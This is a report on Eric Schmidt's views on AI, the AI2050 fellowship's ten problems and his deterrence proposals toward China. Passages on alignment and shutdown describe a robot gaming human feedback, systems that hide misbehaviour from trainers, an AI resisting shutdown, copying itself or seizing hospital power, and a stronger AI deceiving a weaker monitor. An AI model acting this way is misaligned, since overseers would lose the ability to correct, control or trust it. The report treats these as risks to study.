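# Eric Schmidt's views on AI and the priorities of the AI2050 fellowships

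## What AI2050 is and the ten problems it funds

AI2050 is a fellowship programme that pays researchers to work on hard problems in artificial intelligence (AI). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy fund it through Schmidt Sciences, their research philanthropy. Schmidt co-chairs it with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The awards follow a list of ten problems that the founders believe people must solve for AI to benefit society. Schmidt also holds strong public views on what AI will do and which country should lead in it, and these may influence the list and the awards.

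Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government, and in 2021 he published *The Age of AI* with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher. He also invests in technology companies.

Manyika, an electrical engineer from Zimbabwe, spent nearly 30 years at the consulting firm McKinsey. *Zimbabwean James Manyika to head up Google's tech dept* (Karombo, 2022) reported on 26 January 2022 that Google had appointed him to lead its work on technology and society. The post was new and reported directly to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to McKinsey's *James Manyika*. When AI2050 launched in February 2022, Schmidt Futures, the older Schmidt philanthropy behind the launch, introduced him only as its unpaid senior adviser since 2019 and did not mention Google.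 Later announcements give his Google title. He now also oversees Google Research, according to *James Manyika*, a profile from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

One of the programme's two chairs is a senior executive at Google, which competes to build these systems. Much of the programme's design probably predates his job there, since he had advised Schmidt Futures for about three years before the launch. There is no public evidence that Google influenced the design.

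### Money and selection

The Schmidts committed $125 million over five years when AI2050 launched in February 2022. In 2024 the programme moved to Schmidt Sciences, a new organisation that says it grew out of the core science work of Schmidt Futures (Schmidt Sciences, 2024).

All fellows work under one "motivating question" from Schmidt Sciences: "It's 2050. AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society. What happened?" It then asks which problems people solved and which opportunities they took to get there. *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) quoted the question unchanged in October 2026. Anyone answering it starts from a good outcome and works back to the causes. This is a sensible way to find projects, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely a bad outcome is or to consider whether people should build some kinds of AI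 at all.

Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes two kinds of award. Senior fellowships go to established researchers, usually five a year. Early career fellowships go to postdoctoral researchers and academics who do not yet have tenure, usually 15 a year. The programme often exceeds both numbers. Kohlhaas (2026) reported in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* that the 2026 cohort has six senior and 22 early career fellows. Awards used to last two years and now last three. Fellows also meet once a year and can receive extra money for joint projects and computing.

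Early career fellows in the first two cohorts could receive up to $300,000 each over two years. David Danks, a philosopher at the University of Virginia (UVA) and a 2026 senior fellow, will receive $1 million over three years, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. If the other five senior fellows receive the same amount, about $10 million of that year's $16 million would remain for the early career fellows, or about $450,000 each.

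The announced sums total about $62.5 million, half the original commitment, and the five years end in early 2027. Schmidt Futures (2022) set aside up to $4 million for the first 15 early career fellows. For the 2023 cohort, Schmidt Futures allocated up to $7 million to senior fellows and Schmidt Sciences up to $5.5 million to early career fellows. Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced that the 2024 cohort could receive $12 million, and Schmidt Sciences later put the 2025 figure at more than $18 million. The total also includes the $16 million for 2026. It leaves out the first five senior fellows, the extra grants and the running costs, so it is not a full measure of what the programme has spent.

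Candidates for the fellowships cannot apply and must be nominated through a closed process. Most of what is public about the next steps comes from a Schmidt Sciences job advertisement, *Associate, AI2050*. The associate would manage selection and review for both kinds of fellowship, help the director of the organisation's AI institute assess candidates and proposals, and coordinate expert review. Schmidt Sciences also mentions a "review committee" that evaluates new directions for the programme, but it is unclear whether the same people judge candidates.

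Schmidt's influence on the programme's purpose is well documented, but his part in choosing fellows is mostly out of public view. He conceived the programme with Manyika, funds it with his wife and still co-chairs it, and his earlier projects contributed to the list of problems. But in these descriptions of the process, Schmidt Sciences does not name the nominators, the reviewers or whoever approves the final choice, or indicate whether Schmidt reads proposals. A project that fits his opinions may have been chosen because it fits the list, or because expert reviewers thought it good.

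Schmidt Sciences promises that work under AI2050 "is open-source and published", so outsiders can read the results, though they cannot see how the programme chose which work to fund.

### The ten problems

Manyika compiled the list. The current version, Manyika (2023), *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, dates from June 2023. It draws on research and initiatives that he and Schmidt had taken part in, and on many conversations with people who build AI or study its effects. He does not claim that it is complete or final. Each item opens with a past-tense verb, usually "Solved", as though someone in 2050 were answering the motivating question.

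Manyika uses "solved" loosely, to mean a full solution, "dramatic advances", or enough progress "to stay significantly ahead of the challenges" as AI and its uses change. Few of the ten problems could ever be finished the way a mathematical problem can. Computer security, for instance, needs constant work because attackers adapt, and under this definition defenders succeed if they keep a good lead.

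*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on each problem. Its literature search stopped in January 2023, so its account of what AI can do is out of date, but it explains clearly how the problems differ.

Manyika sorts the ten problems into four groups. The first group, capabilities, covers problems 1 to 3. Its goal is "more capable and more general AI" that is also safe and deserves public trust.

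Problem 1 is to overcome the limits of current AI that are "critical to enabling further breakthrough progress". Manyika wants this progress to produce "more powerful and useful AI", with "beneficial and exciting possibilities" that include "artificial general intelligence (AGI)", an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. His examples of work on this problem include causal reasoning, the ability to generate new knowledge and new designs for computing hardware.

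Problem 2 concerns the faults of AI systems already in use, such as bias, factual errors and leaks of private data, especially where a mistake could do serious harm. Leech and colleagues distinguish it from problem 1 by its focus on improving a system's worst results, whereas researchers on problem 1 try to raise its average or best results. A medical system that is usually excellent may still be unfit for a hospital if nobody can tell when it will fail.

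Manyika describes problem 3 as "challenges of safety and control, human alignment and compatibility" in AI that is "increasingly powerful and capable" and "eventually AGI". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Leech and colleagues distinguish problem 3, which is about competent systems that pursue the wrong goal, from problem 2, which is about harm from incompetent systems.

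Leech and colleagues give an example of how a wrong goal can arise. In 2017 OpenAI trained a robot to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched through a fixed camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and was easier to learn, so it was rewarded without grasping the ball. Adding more rules helps only partly, because people struggle to write down everything they care about and disagree about values. Leech and colleagues also describe a harder version of the problem. If trainers penalise the bad behaviour they can see, they may favour a system that misbehaves only when nobody can detect it.

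Manyika's examples for problem 3 include "catastrophic risks" and the "risks of self-improving/self-rewriting systems". The second refers to what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with less and less human direction. Many people who worry about it expect it to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work. Manyika does not use the word "superintelligence", and the most advanced AI he names is AGI.

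Problems 4 to 6, grouped under impact, are about spreading AI's benefits. Problem 4 is to make "game-changing contributions" to humanity's greatest challenges, in fields such as health, climate and mathematics. Leech and colleagues point to AlphaFold, an AI system that raised the number of predicted protein structures about a hundredfold. Problem 5 covers the economy, including the future of work and the ownership of creative content. Here Manyika is especially concerned about countries and people not leading in AI.

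Problem 6 is about who gets to take part in developing and using AI. One of his examples is access to research resources. Leech and colleagues cite a fall in the academic share of large-scale AI systems from roughly 70% in 2000 to 15% in 2020. A philanthropy that pays for university researchers' computing is addressing this problem in a small way, whatever the research topic.

The third group is about responsibility, or in the words of its heading, how people should "develop, deploy, use and compete for AI responsibly". Problem 7 covers responsible research and fitting AI into different cultures and settings. As an example of what can go wrong, the review cites a Michigan system for detecting welfare fraud, in which 93% of the accusations were false. Manyika also lists publication and "responsible open-source approaches" among the unsolved questions here, which is slightly at odds with the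 programme's promise to publish everything it supports.

Problem 8 covers misuse of AI and "competition, cooperation, and coordination between countries, companies and other key actors". Manyika includes it because of the "economic, geopolitical and national security stakes". One of his unusually concrete examples is "avoiding AI development/deployment race conditions at the expense of safety", meaning contests in which each side cuts corners for fear of falling behind. He also wants "verifiable AI treaties", rules for autonomous weapons and a way of "stably governing the emergence of AGI". Leech and colleagues call this a collective action problem because no single country or company could remove the danger by changing its own behaviour. Manyika names no country in the item and expresses no preference about who should be ahead.

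The last group, co-evolution, is about how society changes alongside AI. Problem 9 is to help governments, schools and other institutions keep up, and one example is that leaders should understand AI. Problem 10 is the question of what it means to be human in the age of AI. Manyika takes it from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who expected growing wealth to free people from economic worry and leave them to work out how "to live wisely and agreeably and well". The review cautions against relying on such forecasts, since working hours have fallen by about 25% since Keynes wrote, against the 80% he predicted.

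Problems 2, 3 and 8 are the list's risk problems, meaning those mainly about preventing harm. The distinction is not sharp, because problem 7 also covers harm and problem 8 also covers ordinary business competition. Schmidt Sciences labels the project of Juan Carlos Perdomo, a 2026 fellow, only "Responsibility", which could refer to problem 7 or problem 8. He studies how public agencies can distribute scarce help fairly, which fits problem 7 much better.

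### Building AGI and controlling it

Problems 1 and 3 are in tension, and both mention AGI. In problem 1, AGI is one of the possibilities that better AI might realise, and in problem 3 it is something people will have to control. A funder can consistently want both more capable AI and control over it. Leech and colleagues call capabilities the root of all the value and all the risk in AI, and some of the medical and scientific advances in problem 4 may need stronger systems than exist today.

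Since "solved" can mean staying well ahead of a problem, each success on problem 1 raises the standard for problem 3. Leech and colleagues argue similarly about the whole list, saying that faster gains in capability leave society less time to make systems reliable, align them and prepare institutions. The clearest overlap between problems 1 and 3 is recursive self-improvement. Manyika lists self-improving systems among the dangers in problem 3, while Leech and colleagues discuss AI that speeds up AI research under problem 1, as a possible "virtuous cycle".

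They also doubt that problem 1 needs the help. An entire industry and a large academic field already work on it, so extra effort may achieve less there than on the other problems, which have less money and fewer people. This is awkward for AI2050, which exists to support work that is "typically hard to fund". The best reply is that problem 1 is broad. A university group studying causal reasoning, or ways to run AI on far less computing power, may struggle to find money even while companies spend heavily on larger models. Some of this university research could make AI easier to understand and control, so whether a project under problem 1 makes problem 3 harder depends on the project. Manyika does not rank the ten problems or give a rule for what the programme should do if progress on the first outpaces progress on the third.

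## Schmidt's case that AI will bring great benefits and could escape control

Schmidt has suggested in interviews that once an AI system can improve itself, people should think seriously about switching it off, because its abilities could grow beyond their control. He also has very high hopes for AI, which he thinks most people still underrate.

### The benefits Schmidt expects

In a 2023 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, "This is how AI will transform the way science gets done", Schmidt expected AI to make science "in some ways unrecognizable" (quoted in Semafor). He wrote that AI tools would take over tedious work and encourage breakthroughs "that would otherwise take decades" (quoted in *Reimagining Science*, 2023). He made this conditional on "sensible regulation" and support for new uses of AI in research.

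He has also funded such work outside AI2050. Semafor reported that he was setting up a non-profit, mostly with his own money, to bring scientists and AI researchers together and give them computing power that is scarce in universities. He and Wendy Schmidt put another $148 million into postdoctoral awards for AI in science. In an essay for TIME, they compared AI to the microscope and the telescope, which revealed things that early scientists had not thought to look for.

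In Schmidt's account, AI does best where a computer can check the answer. He told the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in March 2026 that protein folding was "the perfect problem" because it had a defined endpoint, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). He also described a start-up programmer who writes down what he wants and a test for judging it, starts the system at seven in the evening and finds the result the next morning. Schmidt estimated that the same work would once have taken him six months and ten programmers at Google. This method suits software and mathematics, but it helps less where a test takes years, as with a new drug in patients, or where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

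Schmidt argued in a 2025 TED talk that AI is underrated. He said most people formed their idea of it from ChatGPT's fluent writing and have not noticed the later gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success (transcript on Coconote). Those gains allow AI to plan. In December 2024 he predicted that everyone would have "the equivalent of a polymath in their pocket" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). By July 2025 he thought it reasonable to expect "specialized AI savants in every field within five years" (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*).

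That forecast runs to 2030. In October 2026, Schmidt discussed AI's remaining limits with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. A Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), notes that AI had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems in the previous month. But according to the summary, Schmidt thought that AI could not yet produce fundamental knowledge beyond its training data, and that a model that had learned all the mathematics known in 1902 could not discover general relativity.

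He expects electricity to limit AI before chips or money do. In his March 2026 talk, he put the US shortage at 92 gigawatts between then and 2030, the output of about 60 nuclear power stations. Each gigawatt of computing costs roughly $50 billion to build, so 100 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion. He thought American investors could raise that over five years. He did not expect more efficient algorithms to reduce the need for power, because people find new uses for any computing they save.

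Schmidt's view of jobs has changed more than his view of science. In March 2016 he told an audience at Columbia University that AI would affect only very low-skilled, repetitive work (Roberts, 2016, *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*). In October 2026 he told Tangen that a company of 10,000 people probably had "a couple of thousand people who you don't need" (Fore, 2026, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*). He meant staff who plan, coordinate and pass on information, not those doing the repetitive work he had described in 2016. He advised employers to find a legal and humane way to move them on, and expected inventors, salespeople and leaders to remain in demand.

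Three months before that interview, Schmidt signed "We Must Act Now", an open letter organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. More than 200 economists and technology leaders signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. According to Sunil (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*, they wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could bring large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. They wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build institutions that would steer AI to complement people. The letter is about the economy, so signing it does not show that Schmidt fears losing control of AI.

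Schmidt stands to gain from the boom he predicts. Fore reported that he owns roughly 1% of Anthropic, a stake that could be worth $20 billion if the company reaches its target valuation. He has also started a data-centre company, and he says the country must supply the power for the industry's growth. His forecasts may still be right, but he is not a neutral observer. In November 2026 he complained that the industry "does a terrible job of marketing our benefits". TechRadar's *'Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits'* replied that millions of people have used these products, and can appreciate the benefits and still be unhappy.

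### Two books with Henry Kissinger

*The Age of AI* (2021) has a more uneasy tone. In it, Schmidt, Kissinger and Huttenlocher argue that AI can reach correct conclusions in ways that people cannot follow. One of their examples is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found with AI. The researchers trained a model on data showing which of about 2,000 molecules stopped bacteria from growing, then used it to search a much larger library. The model identified a molecule unlike existing antibiotics. The researchers could confirm that the drug killed bacteria, but they could not fully explain why the model had selected it.

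The authors think this unsettles how people justify what they know. Since the Enlightenment, people have expected reasons that others can check, but they may now have to trust an AI system's answer because the system has usually been right. In GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, an interview about the book, Schmidt said Kissinger thought the change as significant as the move from an age of faith to an age of reason. The authors have a similar worry about security, because deterrence depends on rivals being able to judge each other's strength, and that is harder if even the makers of an AI weapon cannot fully predict it. Their third concern is human identity, because people have long thought of themselves as the only beings able to reason about the world.

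The argument about knowledge is the weakest part of the case. Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials can show that they are safe and effective. Opaque reasoning is a bigger problem where people cannot run a trial first, as in war.

*Genesis* (2024), which Schmidt wrote with Kissinger and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, looks further ahead to AI more capable than people. In the episode *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on AI*, the host of the podcast 3 Takeaways introduced it as a book about new intelligences that "will bring into question human survival". *Genesis* asks whether people should change themselves to keep up with AI, perhaps even biologically, or make AI more like people. Schmidt and his co-authors see serious dangers in altering human beings and put more hope in teaching AI human values. Since Kissinger's death in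 2023, Schmidt has repeated Kissinger's view that technologists should not make these decisions alone.

### How Schmidt's view of the danger changed

In 2016 Schmidt dismissed the idea of computers taking over as something out of films. According to Roberts, he argued that AI could solve a problem only after people had done the hard work of defining it. For example, teams of people had spent two years building Google's program for playing the board game Go. Schmidt acknowledged, however, that Google's leaders worried about dictators using AI.

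Schmidt told a security conference in February 2017 that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI. *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt* (Hackett, 2017) makes clear that he was talking about its progress rather than its danger. He had doubted that machine learning would work at a large scale or spread beyond narrow tasks. He still thought general AI was decades away, and he described questions about catastrophe as "ones that we're not facing right now".

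At the same conference he staked his reputation on a forecast that the real story of the next five years would be improvement in problems such as traffic accidents and medical diagnosis. US road deaths rose from about 37,500 in 2017 to about 43,000 in 2021, and self-driving cars were too rare to affect the total. His forecast was better on medicine, since by 2022 US regulators had authorised hundreds of medical devices that use AI, many for reading scans. It is harder to show that diagnosis had improved across the health system.

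By the time of *The Age of AI*, he and his co-authors were speculating that AI would come close to human intelligence "within a few decades". In October 2023 he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called in the *Financial Times* for an international panel on AI safety. They modeled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments but does not set policy. Independent experts would tell governments what AI can do and what is likely to come next. Governments have since backed something similar, the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. Others had also proposed such bodies, so it is unclear how much Schmidt and Suleyman contributed to the report's creation.

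A panel of this kind could warn governments but not stop a dangerous project. Schmidt went further in an ABC News interview in December 2024. He said the dangerous point comes when people tell a computer to "learn everything and do everything", and that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". Confino also quoted him as wanting somebody "with the hand on the plug, metaphorically".

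Schmidt was blunter in a talk at Harvard, which Nikola, an Effective Altruism Forum user, partly transcribed. He said he would "parrot" a speech by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then described AGI arriving within a few years, followed by computers that talk to each other in a language people cannot understand. The timing may be Altman's rather than Schmidt's. Schmidt's own "retort" was that people would "unplug them all".

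Since 2025 he has drawn this distinction more carefully. Almost everyone he knows in San Francisco's AI industry tells him that superintelligence is only a few years away, a belief he calls the "San Francisco consensus." In July 2025 he said that many of them expected AI to transform the world in about three years, while he estimated about six, according to RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*.

In March 2026, Schmidt explained the reasoning behind the consensus. If a company with 1,000 excellent AI researchers built an AI agent that could do their job, it could run perhaps a million copies, limited mainly by electricity. The copies would improve the next system, which would learn faster than people can, and the result would be superintelligence. Schmidt said people in San Francisco expected this within two to three years.

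He did not endorse that date. He told the same audience that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet" and that "we don't have the science for that yet". He had spent the previous week reviewing work on it and found that scientists disagreed about the right approach. Laboratory tests showed it working only in limited cases, which he compared to demonstrations. The consensus forecast is for around 2028 and Schmidt's own is for 2031, so neither date has arrived.

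He may have changed his mind since. On 29 November 2026 the Investment Watch Blog published Mark (2026), *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, with a headline in which Schmidt calls recursive self-improvement shocking and says it is happening now. The post consists of links to two posts on X and has no transcript, so it is weak evidence for his exact words or meaning.

### Whether people could stop in time

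People could in principle get many of the benefits Schmidt expects from AI and stop developing it before the point he considers dangerous, because much of what he expects in programming, office work and science does not need a system that improves itself. He said in March 2026 that if progress stopped that day, reasoning systems "would still have advanced humanity".

His larger hopes are harder to reconcile with stopping, because a system that could improve itself might also be the best scientist available. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says such a system could do enormous good in science and healthcare but would also bring a greater risk of losing control. Under Schmidt's rule, people would have to consider giving up the largest benefits when they were close to getting them.

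People would also have to recognise the moment, which Schmidt has described in several ways. Sometimes he says it is self-improvement, and in a remark repeated by Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), it is when AI agents work together in a language of their own. Self-improvement is turning out to be gradual. Anthropic describes a steady shift from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. Its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the company says "we are not there yet".

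Outside estimates are uncertain too. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's test scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

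Other companies use the term more loosely. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement for his laboratory's latest advances (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). If he is right, at least one company has already passed the point at which Schmidt wanted people to think about unplugging, and it is treating this as a success. Schmidt could answer that he means something stricter. In March 2026 he defined real self-improvement as a system that can follow the instruction to start, learn everything and report what it has discovered. That definition is clearer, but a system that met it might already be hard to control.

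Switching the system off might then fail. A system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if it is turned off, so a capable system has a reason to prevent that even if nobody designed it to want to survive. At Harvard, Schmidt gave the example of a system that learns it needs electricity and hacks into a hospital to take it. A system that could do this might also copy itself to other computers before anyone could turn it off. If a developer has released a model for anyone to download, there is no single place to switch it off.

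Schmidt recognises part of this problem. Confino reported his view that people must ensure AI cannot counteract attempts to shut it down, and at the RAISE Summit he discussed using weaker AI systems to contain a superintelligence. Researchers would have to make such containment work before it was needed. Leech and colleagues' point about hidden misbehaviour suggests that a stronger system might deceive a weaker one.

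Even a reliable off switch would protect people only if everyone used theirs. Perrigo (2026) reported in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that AI companies warn about self-improving AI while working to build it. A company that stopped alone could lose to a rival that carried on. Schmidt's own remarks strengthen this objection. He told the March 2026 audience that AI's progress was "not stoppable or controllable by any government or any single individual corporation", and added, "I'm not suggesting slowing anything down". On the most charitable reading, he meant that nobody can halt the whole field but each owner can still switch off a particular system. By September 2026, however, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had publicly called for slower development, with support from Altman and Elon Musk, according to Dnevnik.ba.

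Schmidt has offered answers to the problem of rivals. At Harvard he said that most people in the industry who had thought about it expected "a very serious regulatory response" once self-improvement begins, and that this made sense to him. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), he and two co-authors proposed that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. He also thinks it may take a disaster, such as a biological attack that AI makes possible, to bring American and Chinese leaders together. In March 2026 he stressed that he was not endorsing this, and he hoped the disaster would be small. But an AI system that escaped control might not cause a small disaster first, and by the time leaders met, they might be unable to shut it down.

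## Schmidt on competition with China and the risk of a race

In 2021, Schmidt wanted the United States to win the AI competition with China. By 2025, he was also warning that a country that tried to win outright by building superintelligence first would invite attacks on its own data centres.

### What the commission recommended in 2021

The NSCAI's 15 commissioners published their final report in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They were happy to "race together with partners" on projects such as vaccines. But they wrote that the United States "must win" the competition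 that was intensifying its strategic rivalry with China, partly because China used AI for surveillance and repression.

The commission asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, which it called a "modest down payment", and perhaps $35 billion to revive chip manufacturing. Most of the world's best chips came from a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from China. The commission also wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips, and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the machines that make the most advanced ones.

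The government followed much of the commission's advice on chips. In 2022 Congress approved $39 billion in incentives for chip factories, and the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The commission also wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in 2026, but the government spent about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*.

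After the commission closed, SCSP, the non-profit the Schmidts formed in October 2021, continued the commission's work. SCSP's *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* (2023) calls American and allied leadership in chips a national security imperative. SCSP (2024) repeated the complaint that the government spends too little on research.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person directing every step. The commission noted that governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. It also argued that nobody could check compliance unless foreign inspectors saw the weapons' code at short notice, which few militaries would allow. The commissioners expected any promises from Russia and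 China to be "empty", so they thought a ban would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. They were open to limits on particular weapons once those limits could be verified, and they wanted the government to fund research on how to do that.

In the meantime they thought existing US rules were good enough. Under those rules, a person must authorise an attack, but the weapon may then complete the later steps by itself. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts this with the view of campaigners who do not trust fully autonomous weapons to follow the laws of war.

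NSCAI's commissioners were stricter about nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to declare that only people may authorise a nuclear launch, and to press Russia and China to say the same. They conceded that nobody could verify these pledges either, but argued that a country has less reason to automate its launch decisions if it believes its rivals have not automated theirs. The same argument could support some promises about other autonomous weapons. The commission probably treated the two cases differently because the nuclear pledge only restated US policy, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would have constrained US forces. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

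### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A few months earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, named after the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. Schmidt and his co-authors thought this would backfire. The project would need enormous data centres that could be seen by satellite and hit by missiles. They thought China would try to stop the United States from gaining permanent dominance, so a programme meant to make the country safer could start a conflict.

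Their alternative starts from the military advantage that superintelligence could give a government. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists and engineers might develop new weapons far faster than anyone else, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Those rivals could not rely on its promises of peaceful use, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. Every other major power would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

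They would also have the means. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that security at most laboratories is lax. A rival could begin by spying on a project and secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing. A government that expects this has much less to gain from trying to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

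The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's project before it is finished, rather than waiting to be attacked. Schmidt and his co-authors believe that something like this already exists, and they want governments to make it less dangerous. They propose that governments tell each other which steps would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that no state attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake.

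Threats of sabotage would not deter a terrorist group, so the strategy also includes nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons. Companies would guard their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI system, and train the models to refuse help with things like engineering a virus. To stay competitive, the United States would make more chips at home in case China attacks Taiwan, and would equip its forces with drones and other AI weapons. The United States and China would compete hard in almost everything, but neither would try to dominate the world through superintelligence.

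### Can MAIM work?

MAIM depends on governments knowing how close a rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold doubts they can know this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm might matter more and be much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with a strong model that cost considerably less to develop than American ones. If the United States overlooked a breakthrough of this kind, China could reach superintelligence unopposed. Or if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a bid for dominance and recommend an attack. Spying would add to the tension, because an agent placed to monitor a laboratory can also steal its secrets.

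Even with perfect information, governments would still have to decide which step justifies sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research, which he calls an intelligence recursion. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that this is about the latest threshold anyone could set. Companies can also approach it gradually, automating a little more research each month, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Abecassis also finds the argument circular, because Schmidt and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat.

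Abecassis also thinks sabotage would delay a project without ending it. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably reached only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If delay is not enough to deter a government, its rivals may threaten targets unrelated to AI, which brings them closer to war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state giving up its project loses about as much as it would to sabotage, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. He and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart.

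Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, wrote the main reply to these critics without Schmidt. They answer that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They do not think the line has to be exact, because the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying precisely what would trigger retaliation. On escalation, they say that a race to superintelligence is dangerous with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce the danger. They hope only to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

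The reply on escalation is partly persuasive, since governments would probably consider sabotage even if nobody had named it. The reply on red lines is weaker, because a foreign intelligence agency would have to recognise from outside when a laboratory had completely automated AI research. No laboratory is known to have done this, and even the companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement.

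Some of the critics would rather reduce the value of being first to build AGI or superintelligence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become resilient enough that a rival's AGI would not be a catastrophe. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. Abecassis wants to keep deterrence but have it triggered much earlier, by chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. That would also delay some of AI's benefits, which Schmidt is unlikely to accept.

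### Schmidt's more recent views on China

In August 2025 Schmidt and Selina Xu, who researches China and AI for him, argued in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too absorbed in AGI. They said nobody knew how soon it would arrive, and the United States was neglecting good uses of the AI it already had. In their view, China was less concerned with surpassing human intelligence than with getting existing AI into factories, farms and clinics, so it might gain more from the technology even with weaker models.

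This is hard to reconcile with the urgency of "Superintelligence Strategy", published five months earlier. If China is not trying very hard to build superintelligence, the most likely target of MAIM is an American company. Schmidt could reply that China might try harder once it saw an American project getting close.

He has also become less confident about the American lead. In 2024 he put it at two or three years. By mid-2026, in a discussion with the economist Alan Blinder, he put it at half a year, according to the Ukrainian news site ZN.ua. The site took this as a sign that export controls had failed to stop China. The controls may still have slowed China down, since nobody knows how far it would have got with unlimited access to American chips.

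By Schmidt's own reasoning, a six-month gap is uncomfortable. In his 2025 TED talk, he imagined two rivals that far apart on the way to superintelligence. The one behind knows it will never catch up once the leader gets there, so it tries to steal the leader's work, then to sabotage it, and finally considers bombing the data centre.

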